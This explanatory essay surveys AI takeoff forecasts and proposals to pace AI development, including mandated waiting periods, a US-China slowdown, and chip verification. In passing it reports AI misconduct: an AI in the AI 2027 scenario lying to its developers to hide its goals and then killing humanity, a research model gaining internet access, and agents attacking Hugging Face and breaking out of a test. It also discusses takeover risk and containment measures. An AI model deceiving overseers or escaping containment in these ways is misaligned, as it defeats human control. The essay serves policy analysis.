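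METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, so the doubling Davidson had in mind may already have happened there. The comparison isn't exact, because METR used a later baseline and measured progress from chips and software together.

### Tools for slowing down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI's abilities grow without stopping their growth entirely. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, a much smaller request than an immediate slowdown.

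OpenAI endorsed the idea in similarly conditional terms. The company said that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, according to a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Altman had already said that society might need time to "harden" against new abilities, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

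Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures from both OpenAI and Anthropic, describe the tools in more detail. They argue that governments have to prepare them in advance, because normal policymaking would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. They set three priorities:

- **Visibility.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving and how they oversee AI used inside the company. They would also report how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers, which would help economists estimate the returns to research effort.
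- **Steering.** Governments could limit how much AI's abilities may rise in a given period, or make further development conditional on safety measures. They could also arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs in an emergency.
- **Adaptation.** Governments would write emergency plans and learn to use AI safely in their own work. They would also fund medical defences and make sure that citizens had AI good enough to detect and challenge its misuse.

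Visibility is the easiest of the three to achieve, and the other two depend on it. A government has to measure the pace of research before it can limit it, and companies use their strongest models internally before anyone outside has seen them. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent supervisors inside AI companies, as the United States does with nuclear plants and big banks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to have nearly the same access as employees. He also wanted governments and companies to control the pace of AI together, and America to seek an agreement with China on safety. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

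### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) goes further and outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. The law would let the government block a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

The speed limit is the most specific proposal for slowing a takeoff. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer.

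A simple model shows how this would work. Suppose AI does all the research, and its speed is proportional to the ability of the AI that the company may use. With a waiting period, that AI is always somewhat out of date. If its ability grows exponentially, then:

new doubling time = old doubling time × 2^(wait / new doubling time)

If AI's ability would otherwise double every month, a two-month wait makes it double every two months instead.

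| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2 months |

The wait hardly matters while progress is slow, but it matters more as progress speeds up. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison is good in this respect.

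The total delay would still be short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. The wait delayed superintelligence by about four months because researchers kept working with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period wouldn't provide that much time.

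Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar results from the AI Futures Project itself. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the rule by improving its AI in many small steps.

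Lifland likes the method but wants a longer wait, and would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Amodei's plan also relies on blocking models whose safety measures haven't kept up with their abilities. Someone has to judge whether each model is safe enough, and that judgement is difficult to make and easy to dispute. A limit on computing power avoids it, although a company could still speed up by using its allowance more efficiently.

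### What companies have tried

Altman said in July that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

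OpenAI described the resulting changes in November. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe. The company reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release.

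Most of these changes help OpenAI contain a model rather than limit how fast its models improve. The exception is the review before staff use, which could act as a short waiting period if the company takes its time. The pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work for a week or two without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but not that it could stop for six months.

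Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model until at least January to work on safety and security, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The delay is about six weeks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted it and reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

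The six-week delay to Anthropic's training run may change very little. The company's other research continues in the meantime, creating a small overhang of methods that the run can use when it starts. Lifland estimates that the delay will put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. In the model Gould and Bostock used, a 14-day wait applied throughout takeoff would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The experiment may be useful mainly because it lets the company learn how staff get around such a rule before the rule has to work.

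Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the pledge almost absurdly small. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's position to an offer to slow to about 50. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström changed the 50 to 85, and still thinks the driver has to stop.

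### A ten-year slowdown or a halt

Plan A, the ten-year slowdown in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, begins with a deal between America and China in 2029. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each side could inspect. They would then set a ceiling on AI's abilities and raise it together.

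In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, they stop raising the ceiling on its capabilities. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Vast numbers of AI systems then work on alignment while people and other AI systems monitor them. The plan puts most of the extra time at the stage when AI can already do much of the safety work, which is when extra time is most valuable according to the overhang argument.

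The AI Futures Project doesn't want the slowdown to last indefinitely. *Introducing Plan A* warns that a deal may not survive fifty years. The Iran nuclear agreement lasted barely two years, and the last big nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous AI cheaper to train, until anyone with a few hidden supercomputers could do it.

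*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for a wider halt, covering the most advanced AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher want governments to first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI work everywhere, and then use it to impose the halt. They want governments to start building it before agreeing that a halt is necessary, much as the employees who signed the July statement wanted to prepare for a slowdown.

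Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not get there first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as America could without losing.

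Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If another year or two of careful work is enough, America might be able to slow down with the lead it already has. If alignment will take many years, as Lifland expects, no lead is long enough, so any workable plan has to include China.

### Would rivals slow down too?

The obvious objection is that a company or country that slows down alone will lose. Suppose two companies think there is a 30% chance of catastrophe if both race and a 10% chance if both slow down. If only one slows down, the chance is still 25%, and the other company wins most of the market. Each would prefer that both slow down, but neither gains much safety by going first. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) applies similar reasoning to countries.

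In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries agreed "to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was no chance of a slowdown, because rivals would never stop. There have been short pauses since then, so he was wrong about small slowdowns, but no company has yet given up months of its lead.

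Small steps also need less cooperation. A country that is six months ahead could accept a four-month delay and still be in front. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a similar argument from Amodei that America has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and can also slow China through measures such as tighter chip controls. But tighter controls could make China less willing to sign an agreement, and without one, a country only a few months ahead would lose its lead during a ten-year slowdown.

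China might agree to a deal for its own reasons. *Introducing Plan A* notes that China shares many of America's worries about AI and, as the side that is behind, would gain from a deal that enforces a tie. America would be harder to persuade, because it would give up its lead.

### Checking that nobody cheats

An agreement between rivals needs a way to catch cheating. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, warns in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that a slowdown would require extremely complex arms control. The complexity depends on what the two sides agree to. Inspectors can see that a data centre is switched off, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a working one is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

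A halt is easier to verify than a slowdown. The technical verification tools aren't ready, so a treaty signed now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). Better tools would let the data centres reopen, which would make a treaty cheaper and more likely. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that the necessary technology could be ready in one or two years. As of August, only a small group of engineers was working on it, according to *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026).

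Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because big data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep customer records. If the world's computing power has been doubling every nine months, the untraced 1.5% is about as much as the whole world had four and a half years earlier. The project calculates that a secret programme with so few chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

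The record of export controls suggests that 98.5% is optimistic. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American restrictions. Under Plan A, both governments would be looking for chips, whereas China has little reason to help enforce America's export controls. But each government would still have a reason to hide some of its own chips.

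In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from past cooperation and argue that verification could let the US and China work together on a wider range of risks. The two countries could begin with a modest step, such as sharing incident reports, and attempt a joint limit on AI later.

### Stolen models and published methods

A slowdown is less useful if someone steals the AI. Davidson warned that a thief with a model capable of speeding up AI research could race ahead while its original developer paused. Other careful companies might refuse to slow down because they feared that one company's poor security would allow such a theft. Davidson therefore wanted companies to have security against foreign states in place before they developed such a model.

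Plan A deals with the theft of methods by making all AI research public. Rivals then have nothing to gain by stealing it, and every country can see what the others are doing. But a secret project also gets the world's best algorithms and can run them on its hidden chips. Openness therefore works well only if inspectors find nearly all the chips.

### Who controls the pace?

A government that can stop AI research can also abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. The independence of the American officials who test AI is already in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been reporting informally to a White House office.

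Clear procedures would help prevent arbitrary or secret decisions to block a model, and for that reason Amodei wants a defined administrative process for them. Lifland expects disputed judgements anyway, because the science of measuring risk is too immature, but would still rather trust the government than let companies judge the dangers of their own work. A fixed waiting period that applies to everyone leaves less room for favouritism than case-by-case decisions.

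David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a different accusation. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies under it instead of the public, for example because only the largest can afford to comply. The charge is plausible for audits and licensed testing, which a rich company can pay for more easily than a new one. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which most restricts whoever has the strongest model.

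According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. But the terms Anthropic accepts in an actual bill will be better evidence of its motives than its chief executive's essay.

### The benefits people would wait for

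Slowing AI also delays the good it could do. Amodei mentions in the September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even a four-month delay can harm people who are ill now.

Supporters of Plan A reply that even with their slowdown, growth would be very fast by ordinary standards. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth.

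This reply depends on how capable AI is when the slowdown takes hold. Plan A lets AI reach the level of the best human experts and then uses it throughout the economy, so people would get most of the medical research while they waited for superintelligence. A halt at late-2026 capabilities would leave them with much weaker AI. The growth figures are the AI Futures Project's own projections, and nobody has seen an economy double in a year.

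*Introducing Plan A* points out that a long delay would also prolong exposure to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that AI might help prevent. As alignment research makes AI safer, each further year of waiting reduces the risk from AI by less but adds another year of exposure to those threats. The essay's guess is that the two effects would balance after a few decades.

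## Which takeoff scenarios matter most for deciding what to do now?

The scenarios that matter most are those where work done now would improve the outcome most, weighted by how likely each scenario is. The most likely scenario may not be among them. The table gives four scenarios, which differ in when AI automates AI research and what happens afterwards.

| Scenario | When AI automates AI research | What follows | What it asks of people now |
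|---|---|---|---|
| Early, software-driven takeoff | Before 2030 | Superintelligence within a year or two, in a world much like today's | Secure the leading models and apply the safety methods that already exist |
| Takeoff in the 2030s | Around 2035 | A slower takeoff, after ten years of AI in ordinary use | Train researchers and build institutions |
| Late takeoff | Around 2045 | Probably slower still, and as likely to start in China as in America | Build up knowledge, money and contacts, including in China |
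| No takeoff in the strong sense | Gradually, with no clear date | Decades of change on the scale of electricity | Make society better at absorbing shocks |

### A takeoff before 2030

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the early scenario as a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's AI takes over coding and then research during 2027, and is superintelligent by the end of the year. A summary from the AI Futures Project gives the speed of research at each stage, and the project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines the stages.

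| Stage | What the AI can do | Speed of AI research | Time needed for a year's research at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work on AI research, faster and cheaply | 4 times | 3 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's work, faster and cheaply | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best people | 250 times | A day and a half |
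| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best people | 2,000 times | About 4 hours |

In the scenario "AI 2027", China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. OpenBrain's researchers later discover that their AI has been lying to them about work that might expose its real goals. Because China is only a few months behind, the company and the US government have to choose between continuing the race and going back to a weaker model.

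If they race, AI spreads through the government and the armed forces, waits until people have built enough robots, and kills everyone with a biological weapon. If they slow down, researchers build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. The committee mostly uses its power well, but nobody else can make it do so.

An early takeoff leaves little time to train people or start organisations. Forethought thinks detailed plans that use today's methods are most valuable in this case. Security is also urgent, because the AI Futures Project judged that no American AI project was on track to protect its models from foreign states by 2027.

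When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the story, 2027 was the most likely year for takeoff in their forecasts, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think takeoff will probably come after 2028.

### How the story's predictions for 2025 turned out

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. It scores each numerical prediction by pace, so 50% would mean that something changed half as fast as predicted. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the non-numerical predictions were on schedule.

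The individual predictions varied in accuracy. The story had AI solving 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The story had AI companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace on its published graph, which contained an error.

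The story came out in April 2025 and put the takeoff about 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would come about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before. Including that in their forecasting model moved the takeoff slightly later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

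Later results were closer to the story. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the 65% to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August. By November, according to Lifland and colleagues, AI's speed-up of its own development was five months ahead of the story.

The team graded its own work, though it published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result. A bigger limitation is that 2025 comes before the most important part of the scenario. Benchmark scores and revenue can match the predictions for years without showing whether automated research will accelerate. The November comparison tests that more directly, but it relies on METR's estimates for one company.

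### A takeoff in the 2030s or 2040s

If AI automates AI research around 2035, governments and companies will have spent about ten years getting used to AI at least as good as today's. Forethought expects them to be better by then at adopting stronger systems. They may also have lived through a slump in AI investment, more AI-generated propaganda and a higher risk of engineered pandemics. The leading developer would probably still be American, but it might be a company that is small today, or a government project. There would be a substantial chance that it was Chinese, especially if China had learned to make its own advanced chips.

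Investments that take years to produce results make sense in this scenario. A student who hears about AI risk in 2027 could be running a research group by 2035, and a politician who wins state office could hold national office by then. Neither would help much if takeoff started next year.

By 2045, China and America would be about equally likely to lead. Safety researchers would have had twenty more years to work out what to do, and might be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour during the takeoff. But they might struggle to find good uses for their money, because many others would be working on the same problems or the important decisions would be made in China. A strong AI safety community in China would therefore be more valuable than in an early takeoff, and it would take a long time to build.

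### No takeoff in the strong sense

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast takeoff. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between developing better AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products widely used. Each step takes time, so a sudden improvement in methods needn't have a sudden effect on the world.

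For example, factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and retrain and reorganise their workers. Safety can also slow progress. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because a car can't learn by crashing millions of times.

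Narayanan and Kapoor say that this argument holds even if progress in AI methods speeds up without limit, so METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't refute it. They also expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction turns out to be wrong, that could count against them.

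A weaker part of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is its claim that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, and no customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving AI systems only the access they need, so they could answer that ordinary security would have contained the agents. But a developer that doesn't limit access this way can cause harm long before the rest of the economy has adapted.

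The scenario calls for resilience, which means being able to take a shock and keep functioning. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend four kinds of measure:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the ability to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to disclose more.
- Preparing specific defences, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and AI tools for people who defend software.
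- Spreading AI and its regulation more widely, through open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three "no regret" policies because these would help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue it, but cautiously, and would prepare to change course if AI's trajectory changes.

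### What forecasters expect

The most dramatic forecasts of late 2026 come from the AI Futures Project. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their various forecasting methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's report.

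In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the superhuman researcher is somewhat less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

Christiano, who proposed the 2018 definition of a slow takeoff and recently joined OpenAI's board, now takes a very fast one seriously. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

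Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a median of 2039 for superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). The survey defined AGI as AI on public sale that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

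| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Below 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 by November 2027 | Developers don't slow down |
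| Sentinel | Superintelligence | Median of 2039 | No slowdown or catastrophe |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as defined above | Median of 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | AGI, as defined above | Median of 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The survey's median dates for AGI would be even later if they didn't assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Experts gave that an 80% chance. On that assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Multiplying their conditional estimates by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

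### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

Different milestones explain only a small part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. The survey's AGI has to be good at every office job rather than just AI research, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to get from a superhuman AI researcher to something like that AGI within months. They also give a 35% to 65% chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028, compared with roughly 20% by 2039 in the survey.

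The survey's other conditions might add a year or two of delay. The AI has to be on sale, but companies use their best models internally first, and bringing the cost down could take more time. A majority of the panel also has to agree that the AI counts, which could add a little more delay if the panel is hard to convince.

Another difference is that the AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI down, while the survey's dates allow for treaties, wars and other obstacles. A successful ten-year slowdown would explain much of the gap, but only if the experts thought one was likely.

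The experts also answered before METR's report. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts would probably give earlier dates today, though probably not twenty years earlier.

Most of the remaining gap is probably a real disagreement about takeoff. People who expect automated research to accelerate sharply will expect AI to master every other office job soon afterwards, while those who expect a modest speed-up will think that law, medicine and management could each take many more years.

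The survey is also relevant to the view of AI as a normal technology. Although its experts gave the latest dates in the table, they saw a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% chance that it would matter more, on the scale of agriculture or the rise of humans.

### Probability times leverage

Leverage is how much one unit of effort changes the outcome if a given scenario happens. Multiplying leverage by the scenario's probability gives the expected benefit of preparing for that scenario. The numbers in this example are invented.

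| Scenario | Probability | Leverage | Expected benefit | Expected benefit if the first leverage figure is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff before 2030 | 30% | 10 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Takeoff in the 2030s | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Takeoff after 2040, or never | 20% | 5 | 1 | 1 |

A takeoff in the 2030s is the most likely, but the next hour of work does the most good if spent preparing for one before 2030. If AI companies would do half of that work anyway, leverage in the pre-2030 scenario would fall from 10 to 5, and preparing for a 2030s takeoff would do more good, even though the probabilities have not changed.

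A change in the ranking doesn't mean that everyone should switch scenarios, because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the hundredth. Suppose that within each scenario every doubling of effort brings the same gain, and that the leverage figures measure that gain. Effort is then best divided in proportion to expected benefits, with half going to the early scenario, a third to the 2030s and a sixth to the last. Halving the first leverage figure changes the ranking but only cuts the early scenario's share from a half to a third, so most people can carry on with what they were doing.

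### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

People who work on AI risk often argue that short timelines deserve extra attention, because few others are preparing for them and because the risk of AI takeover is higher. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill accept both points but think they leave out too much. They compare the leverage of scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each one is.

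Taylor and MacAskill divide the work into two kinds:

benefit of preventing AI takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without takeover

benefit of improving the future = increase in the value of a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

The first formula accounts for the fact that preventing a takeover is worth less if a dictator or a war would have ruined the future anyway, a consideration usually missing from arguments about timelines. To estimate the value of a future without takeover, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all of that value depends on getting close to the best possible future, and multiplied the chances of overcoming four obstacles. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate and then MacAskill's, with percentages rounded.

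| Chance of clearing each obstacle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great war | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Enough powerful people have good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| People reflect well and strike good bargains | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
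| **Value of the future, where 1 is close to the best possible** | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Both of them rate 2035 highest. Their reasons are clearest for the first obstacle, where a country's decisive strategic advantage (military and economic dominance over everyone else) gives a small group the chance to take control. For 2027, Taylor put the chance of American dominance at 85% and the chance of a coup in that case at about 22%, for a combined risk of 19%. Chinese dominance adds 5%, from a 10% chance that it happens and a 50% chance that it then leads to extreme concentration of power. By 2035, a slower takeoff and better preparation cut the risk from American dominance to about 5 or 6%, but the risk from Chinese dominance grows to 15%, and it reaches about 25% by 2045.

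The results are fragile. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. The dates would also differ much less for someone who thinks a merely good future is worth nearly as much as the best one. Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. They consider the general method more important than the figures.

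If the figures are right, a future without takeover is worth about 30% to 50% more if takeoff happens in 2035 than if it happens in 2027. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do more good by working on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

Work aimed at a 2027 takeoff could reduce risk more, because there is more risk to remove and fewer governments and foundations will have had time to address it. But a later takeoff gives the people working on the problem time to recruit, save and learn. They could also employ AI workers for long enough to get a lot done, and a foundation can add AI workers much faster than it can find and train good people.

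Taylor and MacAskill conclude that the scenarios that matter most depend on who is deciding. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, because skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

For work on improving the future, such as preventing coups or helping people reason better, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour focusing on takeoff dates around 2045. The chance of avoiding AI takeover is probably higher by then, so the improvements are more likely to matter. They are unsure whether the improvements would also be easier to make. People would understand the problems better, but today's safety researchers have influence through their close ties to the leading companies, and they would probably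 lose it if AI became a government project or moved to China. Taylor and MacAskill also consider that today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns about human values from human writing, and that later designs may lack this advantage.

Readers need to add probabilities to use the note's conclusions. A funder who thinks a dollar does twice as much good in a 2035 takeoff as in a 2027 one should still favour 2027 if it is more than twice as likely. It probably is that much more likely according to the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, but almost certainly isn't according to those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Leverage has also changed since January 2026. The end of 2027 is now about a year away, so a two-year research project started today would finish too late to help with a 2027 takeoff, while one started in January 2026 might have helped.

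### Which work to do early

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) explains why some work is more valuable the earlier people do it, while other work is better left until the danger is close.

| Consideration | Why timing matters | Better early or late? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | People see distant threats poorly and may work on the wrong one | Late |
| Course setting | A change of direction helps more if it comes before years of wasted effort | Early |
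| Self-improvement | Skills and good organisation keep paying off | Early |
| Growth | Money and new recruits can multiply | Early |
| Serial depth | Some research has many stages that people can't do at the same time | Early enough to finish |

Ord thought specific research done too soon might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Researchers might choose the wrong risk or approach, or spend years on something that better tools would later make easy. An hour spent recruiting or choosing a better direction might be worth ten times as much as an ordinary hour. General resources such as money and political influence are also good to build early, because people can decide later how to use them.

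There are exceptions. Some early research shows whether a risk is real or gives a young field enough credibility to attract other scientists. Ord counted these as setting a course or growing, which fits the general rule. He was least sure about serial depth, because it isn't clear how many years ahead a long chain of research has to begin.

When Ord wrote this, experts in one survey gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, so he recommended spending the next decade mostly on growth and direction. Someone who now expects a takeoff in 2027 would reach a very different conclusion by the same reasoning. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At 20% a year, an hour spent on growth now produces 1.2 hours of work by the end of 2027, about 5 by the end of 2035 and about 32 by the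 end of 2045. Recruiting now is therefore extremely valuable if takeoff comes in 2045 but barely worthwhile if it comes in 2027.

Nearsightedness has also become less of a problem. A researcher in 2014 had to guess what dangerous AI would look like, but one in late 2026 can study agents that have already broken out of a test. That favours direct work now, even for someone who thinks takeoff is ten years away, though they still have good reason to teach and recruit.

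### Acting without reliable probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this way of choosing. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that AI risk has neither a record of similar events, like the millions of earlier crashes insurers use to estimate the chance of a car crash, nor a precise model, like the deck a poker player uses to calculate the odds. They conclude that its probabilities are only personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more. The effects of policies are just as uncertain. Limiting who can build powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe, or make one worse by leaving everyone dependent on a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject.

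The objection is a good reason to distrust small differences. In the invented example, halving one figure changed the ranking, and nobody knows the real leverage figures to within a factor of two. But people who refuse to estimate still have to spend their time and money somewhere, and whatever they choose will suit some scenarios better than others. Rough numbers at least show which assumptions a decision depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise preferring policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

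Some work passes that test at any speed of takeoff. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government help whether AI resembles electricity or becomes superintelligent in a year. Better security against model theft would have changed the OpenBrain story, and it would protect a company's property even if no takeoff came. Christiano thinks companies should pause progress on algorithms until they have it. Releasing the best models openly fails the test, because it spreads power in one scenario and could be disastrous in another.

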